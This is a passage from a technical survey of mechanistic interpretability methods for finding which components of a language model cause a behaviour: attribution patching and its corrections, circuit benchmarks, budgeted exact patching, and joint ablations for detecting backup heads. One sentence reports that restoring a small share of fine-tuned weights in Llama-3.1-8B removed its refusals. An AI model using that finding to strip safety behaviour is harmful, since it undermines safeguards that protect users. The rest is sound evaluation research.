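Working backwards from the output saves some runs, because a component that has lost all its outgoing connections can't affect the answer, so the connections into it don't need testing. On a task of comparing years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

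ACDC still needs a separate test for almost every connection, and its result depends on the threshold and on the order of the tests. If either of two heads can supply the answer, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, and the other then looks essential. Methods that need less compute have since outperformed it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), for example, compared circuit methods and found that attribution patching did clearly better than ACDC.

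### One gradient for every component

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects of all the patches at once. Let $M$ be the score of interest, such as a logit difference, and suppose a patch changes a component's activation from $a$ to $a'$. The exact effect is

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the score changes when the activation starts to move. Attribution patching assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to $a'$:

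$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a).$$

For each prompt, this takes two ordinary runs to record the activations and one backward pass to compute every component's gradients at once, so the amount of compute barely depends on the number of components.

The estimate fails when the score's rate of change varies between the original and patched values. Suppose the score is $M(a) = 10/(1+e^{-a})$, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, and the patch moves $a$ from 6 to −6. The exact effect is −9.95. But the curve is so flat at 6 that attribution patching gives −0.30, so a component that controls almost the whole score looks unimportant.

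### Repairing the estimates

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient over several points between $a$ and $a'$ instead of using a single gradient. With five points, the estimate in the example becomes −9.84. A popular version for language models moves the input gradually from one prompt to the other and collects gradients for all components at each step. Five steps take five forward runs and five backward passes, regardless of the number of components.

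AtP*, which János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, fixes two failures. The first is the flat-curve problem in attention, where a head may already put nearly all its weight on one token. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly instead of relying on their gradient. The second occurs when a component raises the score by one route and lowers it by another. The two estimates nearly cancel, so small errors in either hide a real effect. AtP* repeats the backward pass, blocking one layer's gradients each time, and averages the absolute values of the results, so that the routes don't cancel in every pass.

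Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. They find that the error comes mainly from how the later layers respond to the patch. The curvature of the patched component alone hardly predicts it, with a correlation of 0.04.

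In the S-curve example, the extra term improves the estimate only from −0.30 to −2.06. Splitting the move into five steps and correcting each one gives −9.91. Zhang and Wang's tests on attention heads show a similar pattern. Their measure is the average error for the five components with the largest effects, as a share of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
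|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

The names task uses Mary and John. None of the corrections helped much on factual recall. In Pythia-410M, the single step overshot and doubled the error.

Zhang and Wang left integrated gradients out for the 8-billion-parameter model because running it separately for each head would have taken about 25 days on one processor. But they compare compute only among approximations. A second-order correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each component, whereas an exact patch takes one forward pass and has no error. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang ran tests on Gemma-2-9B, correcting a neuron this way took roughly 8 to 19 times as long as patching it, so patching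 is normally the better choice when an evaluator can do it.

The second-order term can also be used to flag components whose first-order estimates may be unreliable. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, and in the S-curve example the score is about 6. In GPT-2, correcting only the components that scored at least 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. The 28% appears to leave out calculating the score, which already includes the whole single-step correction.

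### Standings on the MIB benchmark

An accurate estimate for each component doesn't guarantee a good circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, therefore tests the circuits themselves. A method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%. It gives everything outside the circuit its activation from a contrasting prompt, then calculates

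$$f = \frac{\text{logit difference with the circuit} - \text{logit difference with no circuit}}{\text{logit difference with the full model} - \text{logit difference with no circuit}}.$$

A value of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. One summary score, CPR, is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, and higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best and values of $f$ above 1 also count as error.

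These are some of the 2025 results. The last column comes from a small model with a known circuit and gives the chance that a true connection ranks above a false one:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small, names | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | True connection ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
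| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The other methods approximate exact patching, yet exact patching performed far worse than they did on Qwen and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts. If so, approximating effects on many prompts worked better than measuring them exactly on a few. Exact patching also tests each connection alone, which can mislead when several matter jointly, but the gradient methods share that weakness. Integrated gradients on inputs did best on average across the benchmark.

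Later entries improved on these baselines. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging the rankings of several methods improved results. Another team recalculated the scores on resampled prompts and dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign. This worked well in most cases but badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients on inputs.

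By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method trains one score per component by gradient descent. Each training step picks a circuit size at random, keeps approximately that many of the top-scoring components, replaces the rest with contrasting activations, and adjusts the scores to preserve the behaviour. Stopping after the first step would give a ranking equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, so the lead comes from the later training steps.

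A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does, for instance because they leave out components that suppress it. Arora and colleagues point out that such overshooting raises CPR and that the score depends mostly on large circuits. Half of the range it averages over consists of circuits with at least 50% of the connections.

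The ranking changes under the other score, CMD. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which learns from patching whole sets of components. In a single untuned run on the benchmark's public test data, JuntaLearner beat Matryoshka's published circuits on CMD. An evaluator who wants to know how a model normally behaves should put more weight on CMD than on CPR.

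Even good rankings miss some connections. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on models with known circuits, 72% of attribution patching's errors and 75% of integrated gradients' errors were missed connections rather than false ones. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant.

All these methods need contrasting prompts, which can be hard to write. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Spectral Circuit Analysis, which uses paraphrases of the same prompt instead. It calculates gradients with respect to the model's weights, looks for directions that recur across prompts, and ranks components by their share in those directions. On 12 tasks in two small models, it matched or beat the attribution-patching family. It ranks components without intervening on them, so the top ones still need patching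 to confirm that they matter.

### Correcting many estimates with a few exact patches

An evaluator who has estimates for every component, and enough compute for a few hundred exact patches, would naturally use the patches to check the largest estimates. GUIDED-AP, the method of Zhang, Zheng and Wang, also uses some of them to improve the unchecked estimates. This is possible because the errors of many components lean in the same direction on a single prompt, and the same component tends to have similar errors across prompts for one task.

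On a single prompt, the procedure for a layer with 14,336 neurons and 256 exact patches is as follows:

1. Estimate all the effects with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons from each group exactly.
3. For each of these 64 neurons, subtract the estimate from the exact effect to get the error, and find the median of the 64 errors.
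4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates outside the sample.
5. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron that has no exact measurement.

The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are −0.04, −0.03, −0.03, −0.02 and +0.50, the median is −0.03, which is about right for most components. The mean is +0.08, which would move most estimates in the wrong direction.

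The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the overall error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the names task in Gemma-2-9B.

With the representative sample, GUIDED-AP had a 17% lower average error than checking only the largest estimates on the names task, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. Both strategies took the same time to run. The reduction in error was 11% to 24% on a 14-billion-parameter model and 14% to 18% on a 32-billion-parameter one, where 256 patches covered 1% of the neurons in a layer.

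The gains are small in absolute terms, because plain attribution patching's total error for these neurons was already no more than 2% of their total effect. In a direct comparison on the names task, checking the largest estimates left an error of 1.29%, and GUIDED-AP left 0.95%. Both strategies identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so the correction matters much less for finding those than for measuring the effects of thousands of components accurately.

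Whether GUIDED-AP saves time also depends on the task. On the names task, it reached an error of 1% in 2.1 seconds per layer, while checking the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, checking the largest estimates was faster, taking 0.4 seconds compared with 1.3 for GUIDED-AP. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP missed the 1% target, with an error of 1.2%.

### Why checking needs the size of an error and correcting needs its sign

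When there are many prompts for the same task, an evaluator can study each component's errors on a few of them and use what they reveal on the rest. Suppose two heads have these errors on four prompts:

| Head | Errors | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | +0.4, +0.4, +0.4, +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 |

Adding 0.4 to every estimate for B removes its error without any further patches. A constant correction doesn't help A, because any correction that reduces the error on one prompt increases it on the next. But an exact patch of A removes an error of 1 each time, whether the estimate is too high or too low. The evaluator should therefore correct B and use the exact patches on A. Choosing what to patch by the average error would lead the evaluator to patch B instead.

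A correction to an average effect helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. For B, a correction of +0.7 would still improve the estimate, while +0.9 or −0.1 would make it worse.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested this on attention heads in two models with seven and eight billion parameters. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and used them to correct the estimated average effects on 100 new prompts, without patching on the new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the estimated averages by 75% to 79%, although the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Using the 1,600 measured effects as averages, without gradient estimates, gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

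On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised the error by 52%, probably because the sample was again unrepresentative. The procedure had measured heads on the prompts where their estimates were largest, and the errors on other prompts could be quite different.

The calibration also has to be used on many prompts before it saves as much work as it takes. Where correcting averages helped, this took about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Using past errors to choose which heads to patch took 1,900 to 24,000 prompts at the smallest budget, and in some settings it was worse than checking the largest estimates even in an analysis of 10,000 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, checking the largest estimates was always better.

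### Letting results choose the next component

GUIDED-AP divides its budget before the exact measurements begin, whereas a bandit method revises the division after every batch of results. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler pays for every pull while finding out which machine is best.

Neuron Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2020, applied this idea to image classifiers. A neuron's Shapley value is the average drop in performance from removing it when various random sets of other neurons are already missing. The method first estimates a plausible range for each neuron's value from a few such removals. It then stops sampling neurons whose range is clearly above or below the cut-off for the top group, and uses the remaining runs on the uncertain ones. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values (a filter detects one pattern anywhere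 in an image) left the classifier Inception-v3 with almost no accuracy.

Ruling out unimportant components early can greatly reduce the number of runs. Suppose an evaluator wants to find the ten most important of 1,000 components and needs 100 measurements of a component to be confident about a close case. Measuring every component 100 times takes 100,000 runs. If ten measurements each are enough to rule out 900 components, the first round takes 10,000 runs and measuring the remaining 100 components 90 more times each takes 9,000, for a total of 19,000.

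A bandit method is less useful when the score has a usable gradient, because one backward pass gives a first estimate for every component. It suits outcomes without a gradient, such as whether another model classifies a complete reply as a refusal. Arora and colleagues handled this kind of outcome differently, using reinforcement learning to train Matryoshka's scores to rank the weight changes that fine-tuning had made to Llama-3.1-8B. Restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values removed refusals while preserving the model's capabilities.

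Choosing tests cleverly can also backfire. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built artificial networks with 24 components whose roles only the experimenter knew. A learning program was given the effects of disabling each component alone and of disabling between 4 and 56 of the 276 possible pairs. It then predicted the effects of disabling other pairs.

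With randomly chosen pairs, the average prediction error fell from 0.034 after 4 pairs to 0.015 after 56. Tomaszewski also tried an "informed" order, which favoured pairs with similar wiring, correlated activations and large individual effects. Across 30 networks, this order was no more efficient than random choice and often did worse when few pairs were tested.

The informed order was fixed in advance and never responded to the effects of the pairs, so this result is not evidence against adaptive selection in general. Tomaszewski suggests that favouring seemingly informative pairs distorted the program's estimates for the rest. The correction that failed on Qwen2.5 probably had the same problem. Measurements picked for their likely importance help find important components but give poor estimates of what the others do.

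### Dividing a fixed number of runs

An evaluator should therefore split the budget between broad estimates, exact checks of the leading candidates, and a sample of everything else. Take Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and a budget equal to 10,000 ordinary runs. Patching every head exactly would use up the budget on nine prompts. If a backward pass costs as much as two ordinary runs, the evaluator could instead do the following:

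| Step | Cost in runs |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching on 500 prompts | 2,000 |
| One exact patch of each of the 960 lowest-ranked heads, on a random prompt | 960 |
| Exact patches of the top 64 heads on 110 prompts each | 7,040 |

The first step covers more than 50 times as many prompts as exact patching of every head. Using integrated gradients on inputs for this step would probably improve the ranking, but each point requires its own forward run and backward pass, so using five points would limit the evaluator to about 120 prompts for the same 2,000 runs.

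The 960 single patches are meant to catch heads whose estimated effect is close to zero although their actual effect is large, like the component in the S-curve example. Most of the patches will show almost nothing, but if any such heads turn up, the evaluator should move runs to them from the bottom of the top 64. The same 960 results also show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low, and by how much.

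Patching each head once can't show that a head is irrelevant, because the head may matter only on certain prompts or have a backup that takes over when it fails. If a safety claim depends on a particular head having no effect, that head needs exact patches on many prompts, no matter how small its estimated effect is.

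## Intervening on several components at once

The rankings in the previous section come mostly from changing one component at a time, which can miss some components. Noising misses a component when another can perform the same function, and denoising misses a component that works only in combination with another.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends running both tests, noising and denoising, and comparing the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to structures where every part is needed (AND), while those that only denoising finds belong to structures where one part is enough (OR). Connections that both tests find make separate contributions that add up. The two tests need matching cut-offs, because otherwise some additive connections will look like AND or OR connections.

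Even together, the two tests can miss every component that matters. Suppose a model gives an answer if heads A and B both work, or if heads C and D both work. Ablating A leaves the route through C and D intact, and restoring A in a contrasting run does nothing without B. The same holds for the other three heads, so only a joint test, such as ablating A and C together, can detect any of the four.

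### Backups in language models

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which might encourage backups by randomly disabling parts of a network during training.

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to answer "Mary" rather than "John". Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

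Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring each remaining head's ablation effect twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. A documented backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed three other heads, which did similar damage. So the ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on the amount of damage.

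The evaluator must already know the primary heads. The evidence outside this circuit is also weaker. In 12 further tests, the scores had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head compensated. In eight other models, the selected heads completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat a stronger control in only five.

Compensation doesn't always require special backup heads. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly cancel what the previous layer added, even in ordinary runs. The cancellation grows with the size of the earlier layer's contribution. If an evaluator removes part of that contribution, the next layer should therefore cancel less, which hides some of the removal's effect. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's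 backup heads.

### Finding one redundant pair among 64 heads

Suppose a behaviour fails only when an evaluator ablates both heads of one particular pair. With 64 heads, there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 possible pairs. The evaluator can find the right pair much faster than by testing each one if every run gives a clear answer and ablating more heads never restores the behaviour.

The evaluator numbers the heads and looks for the smallest $k$ such that ablating heads 1 to $k$ breaks the behaviour. Head $k$ must belong to the pair, because the behaviour survived until the evaluator added it. The evaluator then keeps head $k$ ablated and looks for the smallest $j$ such that also ablating heads 1 to $j$ breaks the behaviour. Head $j$ is the partner. If the pair is 23 and 41, the search goes like this:

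| Run | Heads ablated | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | survives |
| 2 | 1–48 | fails |
| 3 | 1–40 | survives |
| 4 | 1–44 | fails |
| 5 | 1–42 | fails |
| 6 | 1–41 | fails, so one head is 41 |
| 7 | 1–20 and 41 | survives |
| 8 | 1–30 and 41 | fails |
| 9 | 1–25 and 41 | fails |
| 10 | 1–23 and 41 | fails |
| 11 | 1–22 and 41 | survives, so the other is 23 |

This is the halving strategy that some people used on boxes of switches, applied twice. Each search starts with at most 63 possibilities and takes at most six runs, so 12 runs are always enough. No method based on yes-or-no results can guarantee an answer in fewer than 11 runs, because ten such results can distinguish only 1,024 cases.

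The search is sensitive to noise because a single wrong result leads to the wrong pair. If each result is wrong 5% of the time, all 12 are right only 54% of the time. Taking the majority of three results at each step, each from a different prompt, raises this to 92% but requires 36 runs instead of 12.

Large groups may also include heads that the model needs for almost everything. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu et al., 2026) found one head in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points on mathematics and 38 on general tests. Removing any group that contains such a head will make the model fail, whether or not the group contains the redundant pair. An evaluator should first find these heads by testing heads one at a time, then leave them out of the search.

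Opposing effects are harder to handle. If some heads push towards the wrong answer, ablating them along with the redundant pair can restore the behaviour, and the binary search then continues in the wrong half. This could happen in GPT-2 small. On the names task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the model's known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

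### Separate effects and interactions

Let $\Delta(S)$ be the drop in the score when an evaluator ablates a set of components $S$. The interaction between two components is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

$$I(A,B) = \Delta(\{A,B\}) - \Delta(\{A\}) - \Delta(\{B\}).$$

If either component is enough, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If both are needed, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If each contributes separately to a sum, the interaction is 0.

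Vaidyanathan and colleagues extend this to a set of any size:

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{M \in S} \Delta(\{M\}) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \geq 2} I(T).$$

Here $I(T)$ is what remains of the joint effect of $T$ after subtracting the separate effects and all the interactions within smaller subsets. Each separate effect can be split into the component's denoising effect and its interaction with the rest of the model. This interaction is the difference between noising and denoising described earlier. Testing components one at a time does not measure the terms $I(T)$, and the number of possible interactions grows from 26 for five heads to more than a million for 20.

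The same formula works for groups of heads, and it explains the surprising result for all 144. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, and ablating the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Without an interaction, ablating all the heads would lower it by the sum, 6.19. The measured drop was about 2.5 smaller, so the interaction is about −2.5. The outside heads help when the circuit is present but push towards the wrong name when it is missing.

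Interactions also show that only some "backup" heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most similar to name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were in place. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were removed.

Ablating components that back each other up has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as in GPT-2. The joint effect should be smaller than the sum if the components are needed together, because once the first is gone, removing the second does little further damage. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated features of a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. Ablating pairs had 74% of the effect that the separate effects would predict, and ablating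 triples had 59%. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence of redundancy and concludes that the model has no AND structures (structures that need several features at once). But one would expect AND structures to produce joint effects smaller than the sum, so these results don't rule them out.

### Designed sets of ablations

Binary search is unsuitable when there may be several interactions of different sizes and signs. The classical alternative is a factorial design. A full factorial design tests all $2^p$ combinations of $p$ components. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) did this for sets of five attention heads by ablating all 31 combinations of one or more heads.

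A fractional factorial design saves runs by testing only some of the combinations, but can then confuse one effect with another, which statisticians call aliasing. Suppose A and B are a redundant pair, C is irrelevant, and the evaluator tests four combinations:

| Heads ablated | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| A | survives |
| B | survives |
| C | survives |
| A, B and C | fails |

The behaviour fails in half of the runs that ablate C and in none of the others, so C looks important. The same is true of A and of B, so we cannot tell from these four runs which two heads form the pair. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) describes how statisticians classify designs by the effects they can confuse. A "resolution V" design can distinguish the effects of individual components and of pair interactions from one another, provided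 there are no larger interactions. For five components, it takes 16 runs instead of the 32 needed to test every combination.

Shyamal and colleagues also study experiments in which each unit, such as a cell, receives a random combination of treatments. They prove that including each treatment with probability 1/2 is close to optimal for estimating interactions up to a given size. Their guarantee on how many observations are enough is too loose for planning an experiment. For pairwise interactions, it grows with the sixth power of the number of components, which is about 69 billion for 64 components, although there are only 2,081 quantities to estimate.

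Ablating half of a language model's attention heads would probably destroy most behaviours, so evaluators have to use smaller groups. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* first ablated 256 random groups of 32 heads, then 1,024 groups of eight to reduce confounding from general damage to the model.

If only a few components matter, sparse recovery can find them with fewer tests than there are components. Bair and colleagues ablate random groups of heads and fit a regression that sets most of the individual effects to zero. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, they compared the loss of accuracy from removing the five heads that each method selected:

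| Method | Evaluations | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 100 | 48 points |
| Every head alone | 1,024 | 48 points |
| Every head alone, repeated after each selection | 5,120 | 55 points |

The selection is less reliable than it appears from this table. Over three random seeds, the average loss with 100 group tests was 41 points, and the selected heads included only a third of the top five from the single tests. Most of the damage came from two heads, so errors in choosing the others had little effect.

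The regression treats interactions as noise, so it is poor at finding backups. If each run ablates 10% of the heads, removing one head of a redundant pair does damage only in the 10% of runs that also remove the other. Each head then appears to have a tenth of the pair's true effect, and the regression doesn't show that the two are redundant.

*SPEX* (2025) introduced a method that also recovers interactions, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes it as the first robust method of this kind to scale to about 1,000 features. The underlying idea is to code each component as +1 if it is ablated and −1 if not, then write the output as a weighted sum of products of these values, called a Fourier expansion. If the damage from losing both heads of a redundant pair is 1, the expansion is

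$$\text{damage} = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 + a + b + ab),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the codes for the two heads. The method assumes that only a few of the possible products have a non-zero weight.

The Fourier form is also less sensitive to noise. Calculating a five-way interaction directly means adding and subtracting 32 measurements, so their errors accumulate, whereas each Fourier weight is an average over the measurements, so the errors partly cancel.

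Bair and colleagues compared their additive method with ProxySPEX on mathematics. ProxySPEX used 500 evaluations on 96 heads and found five whose removal lowered the score by 42 points. The additive method used 300 evaluations on all 1,024 heads and found five whose removal lowered it by 41. Modeling interactions therefore seems unnecessary for finding heads whose removal does this much damage, though the original ProxySPEX experiments used ten times as many evaluations, and the damage from removing five heads doesn't measure how well a method finds backups.

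### Mechanistic Tomography

An evaluator usually doesn't know in advance whether interactions matter. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, proposes starting with the cheapest model of the effects and adding interactions only if it fails on new combinations. The general form is

$$\tilde{y} = Ax + w,$$

where each row of $A$ records which components one test changes and by how much, $\tilde{y}$ contains the measured responses, $x$ the unknown effects, and $w$ everything the model misses. To include pairs, the evaluator adds a column to $A$ for the product of every two components.

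Erramilli first tested this on an artificial system of 64 components, which has 64 separate effects and 2,016 possible pair interactions. Only two of each were non-zero. Between 64 and 72 group tests were enough to find the interacting pairs and predict new combinations accurately. Methods without pair terms explained less than half of the variation, even with 256 tests. With access to second derivatives, one ordinary backward pass and 12 to 24 measurements of how the gradient changes along chosen directions were enough. The test favoured the method because the system had no interactions among three or more components.

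In GPT-2 small, Erramilli measured interactions between groups of heads that earlier researchers had identified. On one prompt template, ablating the name mover heads lowered the logit difference by 0.46, and ablating the backup heads lowered it by 0.35. Ablating both groups lowered it by 1.87, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

An even larger interaction involved two "negative" heads, which work against names that other heads are copying. Averaged over eight kinds of prompt, removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.27 when the name movers were in place, but by only 0.44 when the name movers had also been removed.

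Erramilli then used 240 combinations of ablations to test which interactions improved predictions for combinations left out of the fit. Including the interaction between name movers and negative heads reduced the average error from 0.386 to 0.259. Including the one between name movers and backups reduced it only to 0.377, because that interaction matters mainly when most of both groups are removed, and few of the combinations come close to that. An evaluator who wants to know whether a behaviour would survive the loss of both groups therefore has to remove both completely, rather than rely on good average predictions.

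In a test of refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with only separate effects explained 98.3% of the variation in new combinations, and adding interactions made no detectable difference. The test changed just eight directions, one in each of eight layers, and measured Qwen's preference for refusing at the first token of its reply, so it doesn't show that refusal in Qwen has no backups.

Whether interactions are needed also depends on what counts as a component. Erramilli studied small transformers built to detect "A followed by B". Separate effects described the system perfectly when the evaluator could change the finished detector. When the evaluator could change only the signals for "previous token is A" and "current token is B", separate effects explained about half of the variation, and adding their product explained the rest.

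### When a complete ranking does not give a circuit

Measuring each component's individual effect exactly doesn't account for interactions between components. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied a neural network whose wiring follows the fruit fly's visual system. It has only 604 types of connection, so Dhawan could ablate each type separately and rank them by their true effects.

Dhawan then kept only the top-ranked connections, set all the others to zero, and tested whether the network's output still matched the direction and strength of motion on at least six of eight clips. Across ten trained versions of the network, the median number of connections needed to pass this test was 320. A greedy search that added one connection at a time never passed within 60 additions.

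Much smaller circuits seemed to work when Dhawan replaced each removed connection's signal with its average during the same clip. The greedy search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of these circuits contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the part of the network that reports motion. The averages carried information about the clip, so replacement values should come from other inputs.

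In a different test, Dhawan checked whether the network's motion-detecting cells kept their preferred directions. Adding whole cell types to a fixed core succeeded in six of ten networks, while adding single connections succeeded in none. This comparison is unfair because the successful sets of cell types contained 71 to 164 added connections, and the search over single connections stopped at 60. Dhawan could then delete 74% to 91% of the added connections without failing the test, so starting with natural groups and pruning them is a practical option. However, the test was lenient, and only two of the six sets still passed when Dhawan also required responses of roughly normal strength.

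### When to pay for joint tests

A first step that takes little compute is to ablate the leading components together and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects. A much larger joint effect suggests backups, and a much smaller one suggests that the components depend on each other. If the sum predicts the results for several new groups, as it did for Qwen, a larger search for interactions among those components is probably not worth the compute.

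This check can't reveal a backup outside the tested group. To test a safety claim that removing certain components disables a dangerous behaviour, the evaluator should remove them and then test the remaining components again. Using gradients can reduce the compute this takes. When Gong and colleagues compared AtP* estimates before and after removing the name movers, the backups ranked above other heads 93.8% of the time, almost as often as with exact ablations.

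For 64 components, the main options compare as follows:

| Design | Runs per prompt | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Each component alone | 64 | components act separately |
| Two binary searches | up to 12 | one redundant pair, clear results, no opposing effects |
| Each other component, with and without three known ones | 124 | the evaluator already knows the primary components |
| Random groups with pair terms | 64–72 in Erramilli's artificial system | few effects matter, and none involves three or more components |
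| Every pair, plus each component alone | 2,080 | no interactions among three or more components |

An evaluator who only wants to find some components that weaken a behaviour can usually test components one at a time. Testing several together is worthwhile when a conclusion depends on a component being irrelevant, or on a behaviour not returning after a removal. Once about five components remain, the evaluator can test all 31 combinations without assuming anything about how those five interact.

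## Interventions that separate rival explanations of a network

An evaluator can know which components matter for a behaviour without knowing what they compute. Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, and ablating a group of neurons makes its answers wrong. The group may carry X+Y, with Z added later, or Y+Z, with X added later. Ablation would cause errors in both cases, so the evaluator needs an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.

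### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a network in simplified form. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set it out as a foundation for interpretability research. The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. An explanation consists of an algorithm and a mapping from parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. It is correct if the two models respond in the same way to matching interventions:

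$$\tau(\text{network under } i) = \text{algorithm under } \omega(i).$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ maps the network's state to values of the algorithm's variables.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which compares the result of an activation patch with the algorithm's prediction. To test whether the group carries X+Y, the evaluator does the following:

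1. Patch the group's activations from one input, the source, into a run on another input, the base.
2. Make the same swap in the algorithm by adding X+Y from the source to Z from the base.
3. Check whether the network's output equals the algorithm's.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the outputs match:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}[\text{network's output} = \text{algorithm's output}],$$

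where $D$ is the set of pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$, and the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

### Choosing pairs for which the explanations disagree

Let the base be (4, 2, 8), for which the network normally answers 14. The evaluator can work out what each explanation predicts for two possible sources:

| The group carries | Source (3, 9, 7) | Source (1, 9, 7) |
|---|---|---|
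| X+Y | 12 + 8 = 20 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| Y+Z | 4 + 16 = 20 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| Y only | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| X+Y+Z | 19 | 17 |

With the first source, X+Y and Y+Z both predict an output of 20, so the experiment can't distinguish them. A single run with the second source distinguishes all four explanations.

The difference between the predictions of X+Y and Y+Z shows why. With subscripts for source and base, it is

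$$(X_s + Y_s + Z_b) - (X_b + Y_s + Z_s) = (X_s - X_b) - (Z_s - Z_b).$$

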